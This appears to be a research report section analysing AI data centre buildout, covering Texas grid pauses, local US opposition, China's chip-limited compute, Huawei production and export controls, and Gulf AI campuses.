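Texas politicians began tightening the rules before the latest rush of requests. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, requires sites of 75 MW or more to disclose information and reduce their demand in some circumstances, according to the law firm Troutman. In June 2026 the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, told regulators to make developers pay for the electrical infrastructure they need.

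On 3 August Abbott went further and ordered regulators to stop approving grid connections for data centres until they had audited every project in the queue, according to the law firm Foley's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). ERCOT then suspended notices to Batch Zero, the first group of large projects it was studying together. It planned to survey more than 400 data centres (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*) and finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*).

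The pause does not affect data centres already operating. The audit covers each project's owners, tax breaks, water supply, cooling and use of on-site generation, according to Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections*. Some developers may welcome it, because removing speculative requests would shorten the queue for everyone else. Patel (2026) reports in *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* that a growing group of operators had committed to Abbott's standards by 10 August.

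The pause could last longer than the audit. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who defeated Abbott in November, promised an "immediate moratorium on data centers" until the legislature passes protections for residents. Her proposals include skilled union labour and an end to non-disclosure agreements (Bickerton, 2026, *Texas hits brakes on data centers — and Elon Musk’s plans*). The legislature next meets on 12 January 2027, so a moratorium could be short if lawmakers agree quickly. A site that generates all its own power could avoid a halt to grid approvals, but not necessarily a wider ban. Developers who planned to use generators only as a stopgap would have to run on gas for longer.

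### From construction site to operation in Abilene

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, shows how long a very large site takes to build and how gradually it opens. Crusoe, a data centre developer, is building it for Oracle, which supplies computing capacity there to OpenAI.

| Date | Progress | Power |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Crusoe begins construction of the first two buildings | About 200 MW planned |
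| March 2025 | Crusoe begins six more buildings | About 1,200 MW planned for all eight |
| September 2025 | The first buildings are in operation | Part of the first 200 MW phase or all of it |
| August 2026 | Parts of the campus are still under construction | – |
| Late November 2026 | Epoch AI estimates the site's operating capacity | 824 MW of IT power |

The first buildings took about 15 months. With a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, 824 MW of IT power corresponds to 990–1,150 MW of facility power. At Epoch AI's estimate of 147 MW per building, that is enough for about seven of the campus's eight buildings. The campus therefore took 29 months to reach most of its planned size. Crusoe aimed to finish by mid-2026, so the last part appears to be a few months late.

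Abilene would have counted as an operating site from September 2025, when it had at most about a sixth of its planned power. It is still unfinished, so a count of finished campuses would leave it out even though it already has just over a million H100 equivalents.

### Local opposition

American local governments had adopted 603 restrictions on data centres in 445 counties by October 2026, 534 of them that year (Miklian, 2026, *Data Center Constructions in the United States*). Many are moratoria, which stop officials from considering new applications for a set period. Birmingham, Alabama, for example, imposed a 180-day pause on applications for data centres of 20 MW or more, but let two projects already in the permit process continue.

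Most of these 445 counties (256) had no project on record when they adopted their first restriction, and only 147 definitely had one. Where a developer did announce a project, the county was most likely to adopt its first restriction within six months. During that period, the monthly chance of a first restriction was about 1.8 percentage points higher. The average across all the counties studied was about 0.1% a month.

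#### What residents and developers argue

Residents object mainly to higher electricity bills, pollution, noise and heavy water use. They also want more say over what companies build near them. In Waterloo, Iowa, residents pressed for a pause after learning that their city had offered a developer tax breaks and land for one dollar. The Hinojosa campaign's *Hinojosa Calls on Greg Abbott to Put Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) says that corporations in Texas use up water and electricity while "the people have no say".

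Developers reply that data centres bring jobs, tax revenue and new infrastructure, and that the US needs them to lead in AI. JLL found that 79% of Americans support US leadership in AI but only 14% support a data centre in their own community. The case for jobs is weak because a finished data centre employs few people for its size. The tax argument depends on how much a state gives up in tax breaks. The research group Good Jobs First estimates that Texas's sales tax exemption will cost the state $3.3 billion (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

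Whether residents' bills rise depends largely on who pays for new power lines and plants. If a utility spreads the cost over all its customers, households pay for part of a connection they don't use. Developers could probably afford to pay instead, because Qu and colleagues estimate that grid limits, reliability and energy prices together add at most 3.6% to the capital cost of a site and its servers.

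#### Ballots and state governments

On 3 November 2026, voters chose to restrict data centres in all 42 local ballot questions that Miklian identified across eight states. The restrictive side won between 60% and 88% of the vote, with a median of 77%. Thirty-two of the votes were binding. Voters refused four rezonings in Wilmington, Ohio, and permission to use land for a data centre in Boulder City, Nevada. Of the 38 places that Miklian could match to the 2024 presidential results, 29 had voted Republican, so the opposition is not confined to one party.

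Other counts differ slightly. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in ten states and a Bloomberg report that one town voted in favour. Opposition is probably strongest in the places that hold such votes, so a median of 77% does not measure national opinion.

State governments have been slower to act. New York became the first to impose a statewide moratorium when its governor signed an order in July (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*). The order covers new data centres that need more than 50 MW and lasts up to a year. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium earlier in 2026, but the governor vetoed it. The state's incoming governor supports a pause.

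Georgia matters more for AI capacity because Atlanta is building so many data centres. Its governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, has called for a pause in construction. Disputes over electricity bills helped Democrats win two seats on the state's five-member utility commission in 2025. Ruddock reports that they won a third seat in November 2026, giving them control for the first time since 1996.

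Opposition has also reached Northern Virginia, the industry's old centre. Loudoun County's board voted in September to pause new data centre applications, according to a headline that appeared alongside DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

### Do the restrictions stop projects or move them?

It is unclear whether local restrictions substantially reduce the number of projects that start construction or have no effect. Miklian compared 110 projects in counties that adopted a restriction within six months of the project's announcement with 788 other projects. Builders had started work on 16% of the first group and 47% of the second. But developers had announced 86 of the 110 projects in 2026, so most had had little time to start. After accounting for the month of announcement and the size of the project, the share started was about 8 percentage points lower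 in the first group, with a 95% interval from 17 points lower to 2 points higher.

Cancellations give a similarly weak result. Developers cancelled 24 of the 110 projects, or 22%, compared with 71 of the 788 others, or 9%. But ten of the 24 cancellations came before the restriction, and six came in the same month. Excluding the first ten lowers the rate to 13%, and excluding all sixteen lowers it to 7%. Restrictions may still discourage developers from proposing projects, which neither comparison would detect.

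Another weakness of the comparison is that Miklian matched projects to restrictions by county, although a city's moratorium does not apply outside the city. Some restrictions also exempt the project that prompted them. Independence, Missouri, paused new applications but let a project by the cloud company Nebius go ahead.

Restrictions may nevertheless become more effective with time. By October, officials had extended 46 of the 603, replaced 30 and repealed six, while another 19 had expired. Most of the temporary measures whose outcome is known have continued in some form, though a replacement can be looser than the original.

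#### Other states or other countries?

Miklian's data do not yet show which projects developers abandoned and which they moved. The share of construction in frontier markets rose as restrictions multiplied, which is consistent with some projects moving between states. But the rise began before most of the restrictions, and power shortages in the old hubs explain much of it.

Developers who leave one county still have many others to choose from. About 86% of American counties had no recorded restriction in October, although far fewer can supply hundreds of megawatts. Companies can also expand campuses that already have permits, because many moratoria cover only new applications. Record construction in the first half of 2026 shows that restrictions had not yet reduced building nationally, but most of that construction was decided on before the opposition peaked.

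New York's moratorium should have little effect on the national total. Companies there were seeking connections for just over 12 GW of large projects of all kinds, less than 3% of the amount that data centres had requested in Texas. A long pause in Texas would matter far more. Suppose that half of the 10.2 GW that Xie and colleagues expect the state to add did not go ahead there:

| What happens to the 5.1 GW | US AI capacity in 2030 | US share of the world total |
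|---|---|---|
| It moves to other states | 35.3 GW | 73% |
| Developers abandon it | 30.2 GW | 70% |
| It moves abroad | 30.2 GW | 62% |

There is no good evidence yet that local opposition has moved a large AI project out of the country. Developers are more likely to choose another county or state, or to generate their own power if the obstacle is the grid. That could change if the states now receiving the most construction tighten their rules together. Texas and Georgia have elected governors who favour a pause, and voters in ten Ohio cities and villages approved limits on large data centres in November. Louisiana and Pennsylvania could take some of the displaced projects, but they would need to find power on top of the 7.4 GW already in their plans.

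## Why does China have less AI compute than its electricity supply would allow?

China added about ten times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025, yet it has only about a tenth of the world's AI compute. It has enough electricity for many more AI data centres but lacks the chips to fill them. American export controls keep out the best chips, and Chinese factories cannot yet make enough of their own. The Chinese government has also turned away many of the Nvidia chips that the United States was willing to license.

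| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Generating capacity added in 2025 | 543 GW | 53 GW |
| Added or planned in 2026 | about 270 GW, January to October | 86 GW planned for the whole year |

The Chinese figure for 2025, from The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026), includes 315 GW of solar and 119 GW of wind. The American figures, from the US Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026), cover only utility-scale projects, and 28% of the 2026 total is batteries rather than power plants. The 270 GW is the difference between two official totals: 3,890 GW at the end of 2025, from Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026), and 4,160 GW ten months later, from Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026).

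China's lead in electricity output is smaller than its lead in generating capacity, because solar farms produce nothing at night. Chinese power plants ran for an average of 2,406 hours in the first ten months of 2026, about a third of the time. Yicai reports that this was 214 hours less than a year earlier. Part of the fall reflects the growing share of solar and wind, but the fall also suggests that supply is growing faster than demand. China used more than 10,000 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to S&P Global. All the world's data centres used 485 TWh, less than 5% of that.

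### Eastern Data, Western Computing

Most of China's internet users and technology companies are near the coast, while much of its cheap wind, solar and coal power is in the north and west. In 2022 the government launched a programme called "Eastern Data, Western Computing" to move computing towards the electricity. It designated eight hubs, three in the east (around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong) and five inland (Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu, Guizhou and the Chengdu–Chongqing region). Work that can tolerate a delay, such as storage, backups and AI training, is supposed to go inland, leaving scarce land and power in the coastal cities for services that need a fast response.

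China also moves electricity to the coast. It began operating four ultra-high-voltage lines in 2025, bringing the total to 46 and the capacity for sending power between provinces to 370 GW, according to S&P Global. A company can therefore stay near Shanghai and still use some power from western China.

The programme has brought many data centres to the west, but less AI compute. *China's AI compute centers*, by the consultancy Sinolytics, found that the most advanced facilities were in the largest and richest cities, while many western sites still focused on storage and general-purpose computing. Inner Mongolia is probably the most important exception. It had 277 exaflops of AI compute in May 2026, or 17% of the national total, according to the research firm Trivium China (2026). An exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second, so this equals 280,000 H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit numbers,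 or 140,000 if it refers to 8-bit numbers. The larger figure is more plausible, because two sites in the province already had about 164,000 H100e that month, according to Epoch AI's database.

Projects in operation account for 7.46% of the province's planned investment, so the full plan is about 13 times the size of what is running now. Trivium China doubts that the plan assumes access to Nvidia chips, and notes that the central government has repeatedly warned local officials against building low-quality data centres that will go to waste.

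It is hard to tell how much of the western capacity is idle, because the government's 60% utilisation target applies to the whole country. About 76% of racks in the Horinger New Area, a development zone near Inner Mongolia's capital, hold tenants' equipment, but some of that equipment may do little work or have nothing to do with AI. China can have idle data centre space and still be short of AI compute, because AI companies cannot use an empty hall if they cannot get chips to put in it.

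### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, runs one of the largest AI sites in the Horinger New Area. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has 81,000 H100e on 170 MW of IT power. The table compares it with another site in Inner Mongolia (Epoch AI, *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, 2026) and with SpaceXAI's site in Memphis (Epoch AI, *Colossus 2*, 2026).

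| | Horinger | VNET Bayin Ulanqab | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of estimate | November 2026 | October 2026 | August 2026 |
| Chips | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | Huawei Ascend 910C | Nvidia B200 and B300 |
| IT power | 170 MW | 221 MW | 946 MW |
| Compute | 81,000 H100e | 123,000 H100e | 1,112,000 H100e |
| Compute per megawatt | 476 H100e | 557 H100e | 1,175 H100e |

Horinger has 18% of the power of Colossus 2 in Memphis but only 7% of its compute, so Colossus 2 gets about 2.5 times as much compute from each megawatt. The VNET campus, which may belong to ByteDance, gets a little more compute per megawatt than Horinger because it does not use the older 910B chip.

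Colossus 2 has about 440,000 Nvidia chips, averaging 2.5 H100e and 2,150 watts of IT power each. By ChinaTalk's figures, an Ascend 910C provides about 0.77 H100e. At that rate, the VNET site has about 160,000 of them and uses 1,380 watts for each. The Nvidia chip uses 1.6 times as much power but does 3.3 times as much arithmetic. Much of its advantage in arithmetic per watt comes from smaller transistors, which need less energy for the same calculation.

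These figures are ratings multiplied by estimates of power and chip type, and no outsider has measured the sites' actual computing output. At Epoch AI's newer figure of 1,246 MW and the same compute per megawatt, Colossus 2 would have 1.46 million H100e, and Horinger would have 5.5% as much compute. The published capital costs, $6.4 billion for Horinger and $35.8 billion for Colossus 2, are not evidence of Chinese prices, because both work out at about $38 billion per gigawatt, the average in Epoch AI's cost model.

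#### Can cheap electricity make up for inefficient chips?

In money, it largely can. To match Colossus 2's 1.11 million H100e, a site like Horinger would need about 2,340 MW instead of 946 MW. At $60 per megawatt-hour the extra power would cost:

1,390 MW × 8,760 hours × $60 ≈ $0.7 billion a year

Colossus 2's servers cost roughly $5 billion a year if they last five years, so the extra electricity cost is noticeable but bearable. Sinolytics cites reports that Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Guizhou offer large facilities electricity subsidies of up to 50% if they use domestic chips. With half-price power, Horinger's electricity bill per unit of compute would be only about 24% higher than at an unsubsidised site as efficient as Colossus 2.

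The number of chips limits China's AI compute much more than electricity does. Colossus 2 alone has more compute than all the chips Huawei will make in 2026.

Construction has been slower at Horinger than at Colossus 2. Huawei began clearing the Horinger land in October 2023 and took 34 months to reach 170 MW, whereas Colossus 2 went from cleared land to 946 MW in less than 16 months. One Horinger building was structurally complete in February 2025, apart from some cooling towers, but did not start operating until May 2026. Either a shortage of chips or late cooling equipment would explain the delay.

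### Which Nvidia chips can China buy?

The US first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as its standard chips but had slower links to other chips. The US restricted those in October 2023, and Nvidia then designed the H20, which has only about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed. China bought about 1.5 million H20s before the US restricted them too in April 2025, according to ChinaTalk. Together they equal only 224,000 H100e, but this understates their value because the H20 has plenty of memory bandwidth and is well suited to answering users' requests.

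The US relaxed its policy in January 2026 and began reviewing applications to export the H200 case by case. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Each could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips. Beijing then restricted imports. It let in the first deliveries in August, but James reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

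By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so the stockpile would add about 15% to China's roughly 4 million H100e, and it would need only 0.7 GW of IT power.

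The stockpile figure comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter ending 25 October, which would be just $4,000 per chip if it covered all 600,000. Either the stockpile figure is too high, or most of the chips were sold earlier or have not yet been booked as sales. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped the shipments, but did not explain why or for how long.

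Beijing is refusing chips that Chinese companies want partly to strengthen its own chipmakers, even though this means giving up some compute now. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, argues in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) that Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia.

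### How many chips can Huawei make?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. The gap in compute is much larger, with 880,000 H100e from Huawei and 23 million from Nvidia. Huawei's total is just under 4% of Nvidia's, or at most 6% within the estimate's range. In ChinaTalk's count, Huawei made a little over three-quarters of China's domestic compute. If that share still holds, all Chinese designers together will produce about 1.1 million H100e in 2026.

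At the compute per megawatt of Horinger and Colossus 2, the power these chips need is:

Huawei: 880,000 ÷ 476 ≈ 1,850 MW

Nvidia, if 72% of its chips go to the US: 23,000,000 × 0.72 ÷ 1,175 ≈ 14,100 MW

Huawei's entire chip output for the year would use 0.3% of the generating capacity that China added in 2025, while Nvidia's American sales would use 27% of what the US added. These percentages leave out cooling and ignore the difference between a solar farm's capacity and its actual output, but correcting for both would still leave most of the eighty-fold gap. This gap is the simplest explanation of why American developers worry about getting enough power while Chinese developers worry about getting enough chips.

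#### The memory bottleneck

Modern AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside the processor for fast access to data. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the US restricted such purchases in December 2024. Epoch AI expects the reserve to run out in 2026 and breaks down Huawei's output for that year by the memory it uses.

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Source of memory |
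|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably from the Chinese manufacturer CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of the chips depend on foreign memory, and there is only enough Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for 240,000. Huawei's 950PR avoids the problem but has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. Huawei therefore sells it for the stage of inference in which the chip reads a user's request, which takes less bandwidth than writing the answer.

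The newest chips do not increase compute per megawatt either. In 8-bit arithmetic, the Ascend 950 is about half as fast as an H100 and slower than the 910C. Huawei shrank the processor dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres each, probably because smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect. The next building at Horinger, planned for early 2028, would add 37,000 H100e and 135 MW, or only 274 H100e per megawatt. Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia. These would add about 80,000 H100e, roughly as much compute as Horinger has now, and would take half of the 950DTs that Huawei is likely to make this year.

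### Compute that Chinese construction data miss

ChinaTalk estimates that the chips available to Chinese companies, whether in China or abroad, total 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is about 14% of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

| Source | H100e | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
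| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | 16% |

More than half of this compute is either rented abroad or smuggled into China. Excluding the rented compute leaves about 1.8 million H100e. A reader commenting on the article cited a government speech that gave a figure of 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025, which equals 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit numbers. It is reassuring that the two figures roughly agree, though the official one may well leave out smuggled chips.

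#### Smuggled chips

Smuggled chips run in buildings in China, so satellite images can show the sites, but analysts who assume that those sites use Chinese chips would underestimate their compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute at the end of 2025.

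The researchers estimated total smuggling in two ways. First, they added up the chips that had left legitimate supply chains according to indictments and news reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100e. They then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, assuming that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of all smuggling, and got 530,000. Second, they multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each sells, which gave 700,000.

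Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment, but $510 million is the only amount that the indictment explicitly says reached China. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia's inspectors found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation.

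The detection rate matters more than any single case. If it were 10% instead of 25%, the first estimate would more than double. Averaging the two estimates narrows the final range, perhaps too much, because some of the same chips may appear in both sets of evidence.

#### Capacity rented abroad

Chinese companies can rent Nvidia chips in other countries, and until November 2026 American rules generally allowed this. The largest source in ChinaTalk's estimate of this rented capacity is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance. Such a site is listed under Malaysia in construction data. ChinaTalk describes its estimate as extremely uncertain, because cloud companies do not disclose how much they rent to Chinese customers.

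Long delays between China and these sites probably don't make them unsuitable for large-scale training, because the chips exchange results mainly with one another during training. ChinaTalk disagrees and considers the delays too long. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, and an export lawyer says that this may have happened in data centres abroad.

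A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 could shrink this source of compute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a note by a law firm, explains that exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. For H100s that is:

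12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) ≈ 760 chips

Colossus 2 has well over a thousand times as much. The rule adds together the compute at linked sites, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between them. It also covers chips already abroad if their use changes later. Data centres that were serving Chinese companies above the threshold before the rule have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS (2026), the US agency that issued the rule, says it is meant to bring remote access into line with the existing limits on physical shipments.

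If Chinese companies lost all their rented capacity, they would have about a third less compute. They will probably keep some of it, because the US may grant licences and future restrictions matter less to an operator that needs no more American chips. The effect on growth could be larger. Technopolis News reports that the investment bank Jefferies expects the new rules to cost Nvidia $44–62 billion of revenue next year. At Epoch AI's rough price of $40,000 for a B300, even the lower figure would buy about 2.8 million H100e, as much as ChinaTalk's total for China, although some of the lost revenue would be for networking equipment or from customers with no link to China.

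### Will abundant power eventually matter?

One view is that chips will remain the limit for the rest of the decade. With Chinese HBM alone, Epoch AI estimates, Huawei would make around 1 million H100e a year by 2028, when Nvidia could be making nearly 100 million. Two gaps multiply together:

2026: 73 times as much usable HBM × 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte ≈ 200

2028: 11 times as much usable HBM × 9 times as much compute per gigabyte ≈ 100

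China would catch up considerably in memory but fall further behind in processors, because TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, can fit about twice as many transistors into a given area as China's SMIC can. Smuggling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could not close the gap either. If China smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it produced in 2028, the smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Huawei's output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

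Software adds to the problem. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, though they could train on Chinese ones at a higher cost.

If this view is right, Inner Mongolia's new data centres will stay partly empty or fill with ordinary servers, and Chinese companies will keep trying to rent and smuggle Nvidia chips. China's share of world compute should also fall, since its domestic production of about 1.1 million H100 equivalents this year is less than 5% of Nvidia's output alone.

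On the alternative view, the chip shortage is temporary and the power supply is a lasting advantage. Inner Mongolia's plan makes sense only on something like this assumption. Power lines can take longer to build than data centres, so a country that already has the electricity can fill its data centres with chips as soon as its factories supply them. Plentiful power also lets it use weaker chips in larger numbers. Huawei plans to connect up to 8,192 chips in one system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's, although chips at opposite ends of such a large system communicate more slowly than neighbouring ones.

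Measuring output in H100e may also understate Huawei's progress for inference. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's output using Chinese HBM would reach 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028, compared with 1% in H100e. Based on rough prices, the two companies' current chips offer equal bandwidth per dollar. Chinese AI companies that have to use Huawei's chips could also help it find and fix faults in its software.

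If this view is right, China's AI compute should rise late but rapidly. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, China makes 18 times as much HBM at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026, and Huawei produces chips totalling 12–18 million H100e in 2030. At Horinger's efficiency, those chips would need 25–38 GW of IT power, or less if they improve as Huawei plans. The US would struggle to connect that much in a year, since it added 53 GW of generating capacity for all purposes in 2025. The same amount would be 5–7% of the generating capacity China adds in a year.

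Chips will probably limit China's AI compute until at least 2028. Even in the optimistic case, Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12–18% of Nvidia's expected output in 2028, and that case assumes considerably more memory production than published forecasts do. China's surplus of power is therefore more likely to matter in the 2030s, and only if its memory makers expand on schedule. Huawei's output in 2027 will be an early test of that expansion, because the foreign memory it uses in its 910Cs will have run out. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 55,000 a month at the end of 2027, and any shortfall would quickly reduce the number of chips reaching places like Horinger.

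## Which other countries are attracting large AI data centres?

Developers have announced almost 24 GW of gigawatt-scale AI campuses in six countries outside the United States, China and Europe, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about Europe's future in AI.

| Country | Campuses of 1 GW or more | Total announced |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates (UAE) | 5 GW | 5 GW |
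| India | 3 GW, 1 GW and 1 GW | 5 GW |
| South Korea | 3 GW and 1 GW | 4 GW |
| Canada | 2.4 GW and 1.2 GW | 3.6 GW |
| Saudi Arabia | 1.5 GW, 1 GW and 1 GW | 3.5 GW |
| Brazil | 1.5 GW and 1 GW | 2.5 GW |

Very little of this capacity is running. Xie and colleagues expect all countries other than the US and China to have a combined 10.7 GW in 2030, less than half of this total. Malaysia is missing from the list because its campuses are smaller than 1 GW, but it probably has more AI capacity in operation than any of these six countries.

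### The Gulf

The Gulf states have land, energy and money for AI data centres. They depend on the United States for chips, and since early 2026 they have also had to plan for Iranian missile and drone attacks.

#### The UAE

The American and Emirati presidents unveiled the UAE's 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as the largest such project outside the US. G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by the national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, leads the project. The first phase, a 1 GW cluster named Stargate UAE, is for OpenAI, and G42 will probably own the chips.

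Builders began clearing land for the first two buildings in June 2025, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported on 8 December that both buildings, which total 200 MW, were complete. The work took 18 months, three months longer than the first buildings at Abilene, and missed the target of the third quarter of 2026 published by UAE Preferred, a promotional website. A complete building may still lack chips. Epoch AI put the site's compute at zero on 23 November, though it expected 200 MW to be running in December. The same developer is about to deliver a 100 MW site in Ajman, more than a year late.

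At 5 GW, the campus could use as much electricity as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The country generates most of its electricity from natural gas, and its only nuclear plant, Barakah, supplies about a quarter. The full campus would therefore need roughly as much electricity as Barakah produces.

#### Saudi Arabia

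Saudi Arabia has bigger plans than the UAE but has built less. Humain, a state-backed AI company, wants to build more than 6 GW. MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) reports that Humain appointed a contractor in September on an "early contractor involvement" basis, which usually means the contractor helps plan a project before there is a full construction contract.

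The projects that are further along are much smaller. Humain and DataVolt have started work on the first 100 MW of a 1.5 GW campus at Oxagon on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Oxagon is part of NEOM, a new region that Saudi Arabia is developing. DataVolt is trying to build faster there so that it can sell compute abroad, according to Martin's *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* (2026).

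Humain is also seeking a builder for a 100 MW site in Riyadh, with an option to expand to 200 MW. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) puts the contract at about $1 billion. That is close to Epoch AI's average of $1.2 billion per 100 MW for buildings, land and utility works, so it almost certainly leaves out the chips, which would cost more than twice as much.

Saudi Arabia's loans to Humain suggest that it expects power connections to be a bottleneck. In November 2026 a state infrastructure fund agreed to lend the company up to $373 million for substations and power lines that could serve 1 GW, and up to $293 million to buy chips for only 25 MW, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). At Epoch AI's average cost, servers and networks for 25 MW come to about $650 million, so the second loan would cover less than half.

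American companies will be important users here too. Humain plans to add 84 MW of Nvidia systems, and *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (The National, 2026) reports that 50 MW of this is for an unnamed American customer. The expansion will bring about 27,000 chips between late 2026 and 2027 (EconoTimes, *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA*, 2026). Amazon is also ready to launch a Saudi cloud project in 2026 (Combs, *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*, 2026). However, a general cloud service may contain few AI chips.

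#### How American licences limit the Gulf

The US extended its chip controls to the UAE, Saudi Arabia and several other countries in 2023, as the researcher Lennart Heim recounts in ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*. To get chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the US. Export agreements reportedly allow G42, Oracle or both to buy 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Epoch AI expects Stargate UAE to have 253,000 H100e at 200 MW and about 2 million at 1 GW. At Colossus 2's average of 2.5 H100e per chip, it would need:

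First 200 MW: 253,000 ÷ 2.5 ≈ 100,000 chips

Next 800 MW: 1,768,000 ÷ 2.5 ≈ 710,000 chips

The first two buildings would use a full year's allowance of chips, and the rest of the cluster would need about seven more years' worth. Epoch AI nevertheless expects the cluster to reach 1 GW in January 2028, because it assumes the later buildings will have newer chips with about 75% more compute per megawatt. If the allowance began in 2025, the buyers could have 300,000 chips by the end of 2027, leaving 200,000 for the last 800 MW. Each of those 200,000 chips would need to provide nearly 9 H100e. Nvidia's next generation may come close to that, but the schedule leaves almost no room for a delayed or smaller licence.

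The cluster may also be smaller than Epoch AI projects. Stargate UAE's reported cost is $30 billion, but Epoch AI's cost model gives $37.9 billion for 1 GW of IT power. The $30 billion figure matches the model's average for 1 GW of facility power. If the companies are counting facility power, the site will have about a fifth less compute than Epoch AI expects.

#### What the war changed

After the US and Israel attacked Iran in early 2026, Iran began firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March, the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region had not fully recovered by September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and showed its location, near an air base that hosts American troops.

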